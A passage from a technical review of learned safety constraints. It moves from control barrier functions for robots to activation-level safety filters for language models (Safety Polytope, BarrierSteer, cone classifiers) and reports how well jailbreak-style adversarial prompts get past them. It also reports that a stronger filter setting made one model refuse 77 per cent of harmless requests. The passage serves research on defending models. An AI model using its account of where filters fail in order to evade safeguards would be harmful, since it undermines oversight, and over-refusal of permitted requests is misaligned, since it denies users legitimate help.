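| Robot that can stop instantly | 0 and 9.8 | 0 and 80.6 | 0 and 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 and 95.0 | 0.2 and 99.8 | 0.6 and 99.4 |
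| Car with a fixed speed | 69.3 and 6.4 | 1.8 and 97.6 | 0.3 and 99.6 |
| Quadrotor near the ground | 75.0 and 0 | 17.1 and 77.2 | 1.5 and 98.0 |

On the first three systems, learned labels worked nearly as well as true ones. The quadrotor, which has six state variables, crashed about eleven times as often with learned labels as with true ones. Half of that gap arose because the method, to save time, trained the barrier only in the last round and searched a grid of commands for safe ones in earlier rounds. Without this shortcut, the collision rate fell to 9.3 per cent and the success rate rose to 87.6 per cent, but training took about a quarter longer. Another baseline, which labels a state as unsafe if an action unlike the expert's leads to it, crashed the quadrotor in 66 per cent of runs.

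The demonstrations suited the method well because they came from safety filters built around the same reference controller, so these experts departed from it only for safety. Human drivers also depart from a controller for other reasons, which the method could wrongly learn as constraints. Even with the artificial experts, the constraint network classified regions far from the obstacle as forbidden because no demonstration had gone there.

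### What a learned barrier certifies

The theorem behind the filter requires a function that satisfies the rate condition throughout the safe set, but ICL-CBF trains for the condition only at sampled states, and a low training loss does not rule out violations between them. Its labels come from a network that approximates the tube, so they may mark as safe a set in which the vehicle cannot remain. For example, if they mark the car as safe at 20 m/s and 35 metres with weak brakes, no function can both agree with the labels and satisfy the condition. According to the paper, neural barriers give up the guarantee of correctness in exchange for easier design and better scaling. The evidence for ICL-CBF's safety is therefore the collision rates in the table.

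Derajić points out that a slight error in h near the boundary can make the filter accept an unsafe state. An error in the slope of h can make the filter choose the wrong command even where the sign of h is right. If the quadratic programme has no solution, a common remedy is to allow a small, penalised violation, but the guarantee doesn't apply while the violation lasts.

Newer work needs less knowledge but makes a stronger assumption about the data. In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) learn a barrier from recordings of the expert's states but not its actions, and without a reference controller. They train the barrier and an imitating policy together, treating everything the expert does as safe and everything the learner does as unsafe. They report fewer collisions in simulated navigation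 and tested the method on a real robot with new arrangements of obstacles. But as the learner improves, more of the behaviour labelled unsafe is harmless, the same difficulty that Peng and Billard found in ordinary classifiers.

Derajić's own method computes the distance to the obstacles directly and trains a network to predict only a correction for the robot's motion, which is subtracted from that distance and can't be negative. The function p − v²/10 has this form. If the network is wrong, the robot may start braking too late, but the function can never mark a position inside a known obstacle as safe. The obstacles have to come from a map or from sensors, so the method doesn't learn unwritten rules. A failure set learned from demonstrations could in principle replace the map, and a new robot would then need only a new correction.

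## Safety polytopes inside language models

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduces Safety Polytope (SaP), which checks a language model's internal state before each new word and moves that state back into a learned safe region if it has left. This is similar to the safety filters for cars, which replace a dangerous command before the car carries it out. The safe region has flat sides, like the convex hull of Lindner and colleagues, but SaP finds those sides by a different procedure that doesn't preserve the hull's guarantee.

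### Text as a decision process

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the CMDP that Chen and colleagues describe, the state is the text so far, each action adds a token to it, and the language model is the policy. The costs would measure harm, such as incitement or help with a crime, but nobody knows how to write them down. Chen and colleagues instead use texts labelled safe or unsafe, and interpret each label as indicating whether the expected future cost from that text is within the budget.

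The features come from the language model itself. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, which depends on all the text up to that point. SaP uses the latest token's activation at one layer. This list has 4,096 numbers in Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B and 1,536 in Qwen2-1.5B. (The last part of each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters.)

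Flat boundaries are plausible because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. The evidence for this idea is empirical, whereas the flat sides of the hull follow from the assumption of linear costs.

### Fitting the facets

SaP counts a feature vector f as safe if it satisfies K inequalities,

φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K,

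where φₖ holds the weights of the k-th facet and ξₖ is its limit. Quickhull would be far too slow in thousands of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues adapt the convex polytope machine, which Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues introduced in *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine*. This classifier encloses one class and leaves the other outside. A point is inside only if it satisfies every inequality, but breaking one is enough to put it outside. This suits safety, because a text can be harmful in one way and harmless in all others.

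Training minimises the sum of four terms:

- For each safe example and each facet, max(0, κ + φₖ·f − ξₖ). This is zero if the example is inside the facet by at least the margin κ.
- For each unsafe example, max(0, κ − φ_z·f + ξ_z), where z is the one facet assigned to that example, usually the one it exceeds most. This is zero if the example is beyond the facet by at least κ.
- A penalty on the size of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.
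- A penalty on the squared weights, which keeps them small.

Suppose feature p measures how strongly a text concerns weapons, and feature q measures how much practical detail it gives. Facet A is p + 2q ≤ 8, facet B is p ≤ 4, and the margin is 1. Real features do not come with names like these.

| Text | p and q | Amount over A | Amount over B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of a war, safe | 3 and 1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
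| News report of an attack, safe | 3.5 and 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 |
| Instructions for making a weapon, unsafe | 3 and 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Call to violence, unsafe | 4.5 and 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The facets classify all four texts correctly, but the news report is too close to both facets and the call to violence is barely beyond B. Raising A's limit to 8.5 would reduce the loss by 0.5, and the instructions would still exceed that limit by 2.5. Raising B's limit would reduce the loss on the news report and increase the loss on the call to violence by the same amount.

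Assigning unsafe examples to facets is the hard part. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that if the right assignment were known, the problem would split into K independent support vector machines, which are easy to train. Without it, training tends to assign most unsafe examples to a few facets and leave the others unused. They therefore use a heuristic that moves examples to other facets when the entropy of the assignment, which measures how evenly the examples are spread across facets, falls below a target.

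Chen and colleagues used a version of this heuristic but still found many idle facets, which they attribute to the design of the loss. Their entropy target may also contribute. It is half the maximum entropy, which an even spread over only √K of the K facets already reaches. With 36 facets, using six equally and leaving the other 30 idle would meet the target.

### The concept encoder

One number in an activation often responds to several unrelated concepts, so SaP passes the activation through a concept encoder before applying the facets. The encoder computes 16,384 features, each a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and replaces negative values with zero. Together with the penalty on the features, this should leave only a few features active for each text and give each feature a narrower meaning.

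Chen and colleagues looked for such meanings with BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm. Training used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Without the encoder, one facet was strongly associated with eight categories. With it, strong associations were more often limited to a single category. When they masked words in texts about child abuse, one facet reacted most to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. However, the association scores are relative, so each category's most strongly associated facet gets a score of 1, even if the association is weak.

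The safe region is convex in the encoded features, but because of the encoder, it need not be convex in the original activations. For example, if an activation is a single number h, the encoder could compute the features max(0, h) and max(0, −h). A facet that requires their sum to be at least 1 then permits h = 2 and h = −2 but excludes their midpoint, 0.

### Moving an activation back inside

When an activation is outside the polytope, SaP looks for the closest activation whose features satisfy all the limits, measuring closeness by the sum of the absolute changes. In the example, p and q can be treated as the activation itself. The weapon instructions at (3, 4) exceed facet A by 3. Lowering q by 1.5 corrects this, while lowering p alone would take a change of 3, so the nearest safe point is (3, 2.5). The language model then computes its remaining layers from the corrected activation and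 chooses the next token. Lowering q should make the text vaguer if q does measure practical detail.

SaP only approximates this nearest point. It takes 100 gradient steps on a sum of the distance, a penalty for limits the activation still exceeds, and a reward for moving further inside the limits it already satisfies. For Qwen2-1.5B, the penalty has a weight of 10 and the reward a weight of 5,000, so the corrected activation may end up far from the closest safe one.

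### What is lost on the way from the hull

The hull needs only safe demonstrations, but SaP also needs unsafe texts, which someone must produce and label. In the experiments with adversarial prompts, Chen and colleagues give every token in an answer the label of the whole answer. A harmless opening sentence therefore counts as unsafe if the answer later becomes harmful.

SaP learns a safe set of states instead of a safe set of policies, because each of its data points is an activation that represents a single moment in a single text. The hull's safety proof relies on mixing whole policies, so it does not apply to these activations, and nothing ensures that an activation halfway between two safe ones leads to safe text.

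Finally, the polytope is not an inner approximation of the safe set, because its facets separate labelled examples instead of enclosing the safe ones. In the weapons example, the hull of the two safe texts is the line segment from (3, 1) to (3.5, 2), but the polytope also includes (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), where there are no examples. If a third feature measured fraud and neither facet gave it any weight, the polytope would permit any amount of fraud. Training can also leave known unsafe examples inside the polytope, since it penalises such errors without ruling them out.

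The available theory concerns average errors. Kantchelian and colleagues bound the error rate on new examples by the training loss plus a term that shrinks with more training examples, though they call the bound very loose. Chen and colleagues derive the number of examples needed to learn a polytope, assuming among other things that some polytope separates the two classes perfectly. Both results apply to new examples from the same source as the training data, so they don't cover an attacker who searches for texts on which SaP fails.

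### Results on three language models

Chen and colleagues tested SaP with nine kinds of adversarial prompt, which are worded to make a model comply with a harmful request. They trained it on the three most effective kinds other than the strongest, which they used only for testing. For comparison, they trained a plain neural classifier with about as many parameters and used it to correct activations in the same way. The table gives averages over the nine kinds. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

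| Measure | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy, polytope | 91.2% | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| Classification accuracy, plain classifier | 97.3% | 92.9% | 87.6% |
| Harmful outputs, unprotected | 12.9% | 55.8% | 27.6% |
| Harmful outputs, polytope | 0.3% | 3.3% | 11.8% |
| Harmful outputs, plain classifier | 5.1% | 40.5% | 16.4% |
| General knowledge, unprotected | 45.8% | 63.4% | 52.7% |
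| General knowledge, polytope | 45.7% | 63.3% | 52.7% |

The plain classifier was better at recognising unsafe text but much worse at preventing it. A correction depends on the direction in which the classifier's score changes, and accuracy on labelled examples doesn't measure whether that direction leads to safe text. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good geometric model of the activations is essential.

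Almost all of Qwen2's remaining harmful outputs came from the strongest kind of prompt, which Chen and colleagues had kept for testing. It succeeded on Qwen2 every time, with or without SaP. On the other eight kinds, SaP reduced Qwen2's harmful outputs from an average of 18.5 to 0.8 per cent. With SaP, the strongest kind succeeded 2 per cent of the time on Llama2 and 14 per cent on Ministral.

The concept encoder mattered most for Ministral. Across seven kinds of prompt, an average of 51.5 per cent of Ministral's outputs were harmful without the encoder and 1.7 per cent with it, whereas Qwen2 did no better with it. Adding facets reduced harmful outputs until there were about 20 facets for Llama2 and about 30 for the other two models. Extra facets made less difference to classification: accuracy on all of BeaverTails rose from 81.2 per cent with one facet to 82.2 per cent with several for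 Llama2, and by 2 percentage points or less for the others.

Chen and colleagues report that SaP often made Ministral produce incoherent text in response to adversarial prompts. Incoherent text counts as harmless, so a low rate of harmful output does not mean that the answers were useful. Another language model graded answers in ordinary conversations out of 10. With SaP, the average grade rose from 7.3 to 8.3 for Ministral and from 6.0 to 6.6 for Llama2, but fell from 6.0 to 5.5 for Qwen2.

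The exam scores also don't reflect some false alarms. In a variant where the system wrote "Sorry" whenever the polytope marked an activation as unsafe, Ministral's exam score dropped from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent, so the polytope must have marked many harmless exam questions as unsafe. Correcting the activations instead hardly affected the score, presumably because the model could still pick the right answer.

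### A test on new requests

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) retested SaP in *BarrierSteer*, where they developed a rival method. They trained on 320 harmful requests and tested on 80 others. The original test was probably easier. Its Llama2 results for one kind of prompt used in training are multiples of 1/400, and the text part of the benchmark has 400 requests in all, so the test probably included requests that had also supplied training data.

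BarrierSteer replaces the flat facets with neural control barrier functions trained on activations labelled safe or unsafe. It combines several of them into a single smooth function that never exceeds the lowest of them. When that function is negative, BarrierSteer uses a formula to change the activation so that it meets the same kind of rate condition as a car's safety filter. Unlike a car, which has limited braking force, software can change an activation in any direction, so it can satisfy the condition wherever the function has a non-zero slope.

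Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful outputs for nine kinds of prompt used in training, then the percentage for an adaptive kind that no method was trained on.

| Model | Unprotected | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 and 70.0 | 8.0 and 67.3 | 0.0 and 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 and 74.0 | 23.9 and 70.0 | 0.8 and 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 and 72.0 | 6.9 and 76.0 | 1.3 and 1.6 |
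| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 and 62.0 | 5.4 and 63.3 | 0.7 and 24.8 |

SaP still helped three of the four models with familiar kinds of prompt but gave almost no protection against the unfamiliar kind. Tran and colleagues stood to benefit from a weak result for SaP, although they tried other correction strengths and none closed the gap. MMLU scores stayed almost the same. Qwen2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9 to 12.6 per cent with SaP, but it fell about as far with three of the other four methods that edit activations, including BarrierSteer.

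SaP is also slow. On Qwen2, each corrected token took an extra 191 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 for BarrierSteer. If SaP had to correct every token of a 300-token answer, this would add almost a minute.

Tran and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to curved boundaries. In a separate test on Qwen2 with 14 categories of harm, they replaced the neural networks with flat boundaries and kept the rest of the method. The rate of harmful outputs was 22.8 per cent without protection, 2.9 per cent with flat boundaries and 0.9 per cent with the neural networks. Flat boundaries thus provided most of the benefit, so how a method trains its boundaries and corrects activations may matter more than whether the boundaries curve.

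BarrierSteer's theorem gives only a weak guarantee at the setting used in the table, α = 0.01. If an activation is outside the learned safe region, one correction reduces the violation to at most e^(−α) times its previous size, which at this setting guarantees a reduction of only about 1 per cent. A higher α strengthens the guarantee but makes the model less useful. At α = 1, Qwen2's harmful outputs on the adaptive prompts fell from 24.8 to 2.7 per cent, but its MMLU score fell from 55.7 to 37.8 and it refused 77 per cent of the harmless requests in a test of over-refusal. The theorem also doesn't guarantee safe text if the networks have learned the wrong region.

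### Two facets, and cones in place of planes

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) ask how many facets a polytope needs. They train a separate polytope for each of the 14 BeaverTails categories. On Qwen2-1.5B, the best number of facets ranged from 5 to 25 when the facets started in random directions.

A sparse autoencoder then replaces the concept encoder. Like the concept encoder, it turns an activation into a list of mostly zero features, but it must be able to rebuild the activation from them. An algorithm groups the unsafe examples into clusters in this feature space, and each cluster provides the starting direction for one facet. This procedure set the number of facets to two for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies between 95 and 99 per cent.

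Uehara and colleagues call two facets optimal, but they choose the number by silhouette score rather than accuracy. The score compares an example's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. It needs at least two clusters, so they could hardly have chosen a single facet this way. On Qwen2-1.5B, average accuracy fell from 88.4 per cent with the best random configurations to 86.8 per cent with the autoencoder, and accuracy for child abuse from 93 to 83 per cent.

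The autoencoder may not be the reason two facets work so well on Qwen3.5-9B. When Uehara and colleagues compared layers, they used two facets with random starting directions. At the layer used in the main experiment, these averaged 97.2 per cent accuracy, about the same as the 97.0 per cent with the autoencoder.

They also try cones instead of flat facets. A cone has a tip, an axis and an opening angle α, and an activation is unsafe if the direction from the tip to the activation is within α of the axis. At 90 degrees the cone is a half-space, so a flat facet is a special case. In the weapons example, facet B is a 90-degree cone with its tip at (4, 0) and its axis along p. If the angle shrinks to 60 degrees, the cone no longer contains the call to violence at (4.5, 1), because its direction from the tip is 63 degrees from the axis. A text at (6, 1) is 27 degrees from the axis and remains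 unsafe.

Training a cone's direction and angle together often widened it until it was almost flat, and accuracy was as low as 53.5 per cent. Uehara and colleagues therefore train the direction first, then the angle, then both, which raised accuracy to at least 93 per cent in every category of that experiment. In a combined test of all categories with 36 constraints, cones trained in a single phase were slightly more accurate than flat facets, at 95.6 per cent against 94.0.

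The improvement came from fewer false alarms. Averaged over the categories, cones wrongly marked 3.8 per cent of safe texts as unsafe, compared with 7.9 per cent for flat facets, but they missed slightly more unsafe texts, 5.7 per cent against 5.3. The comparison favours cones because the method rescales their directions to equal length, but not those of the flat facets. Uehara and colleagues attribute the polytope's lower accuracy to this difference.

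These accuracies come from texts of the same kind as the training data. Uehara and colleagues did not test adversarial prompts or measure how cones affect general ability, but they tried the flat polytope as a filter for Qwen2-1.5B on 482 prompts. The share of harmful prompts blocked rose from 82.4 to 84.1 per cent, while the share of helpful prompts allowed fell from 96.5 to 89.3 per cent.

The largest model in these experiments was gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters. Uehara and colleagues used it only for classification, where two flat facets reached 88.1 per cent at the better of two layers. The largest model whose activations were corrected was Gemma-2-9B. Tran and colleagues leave frontier models to future work.
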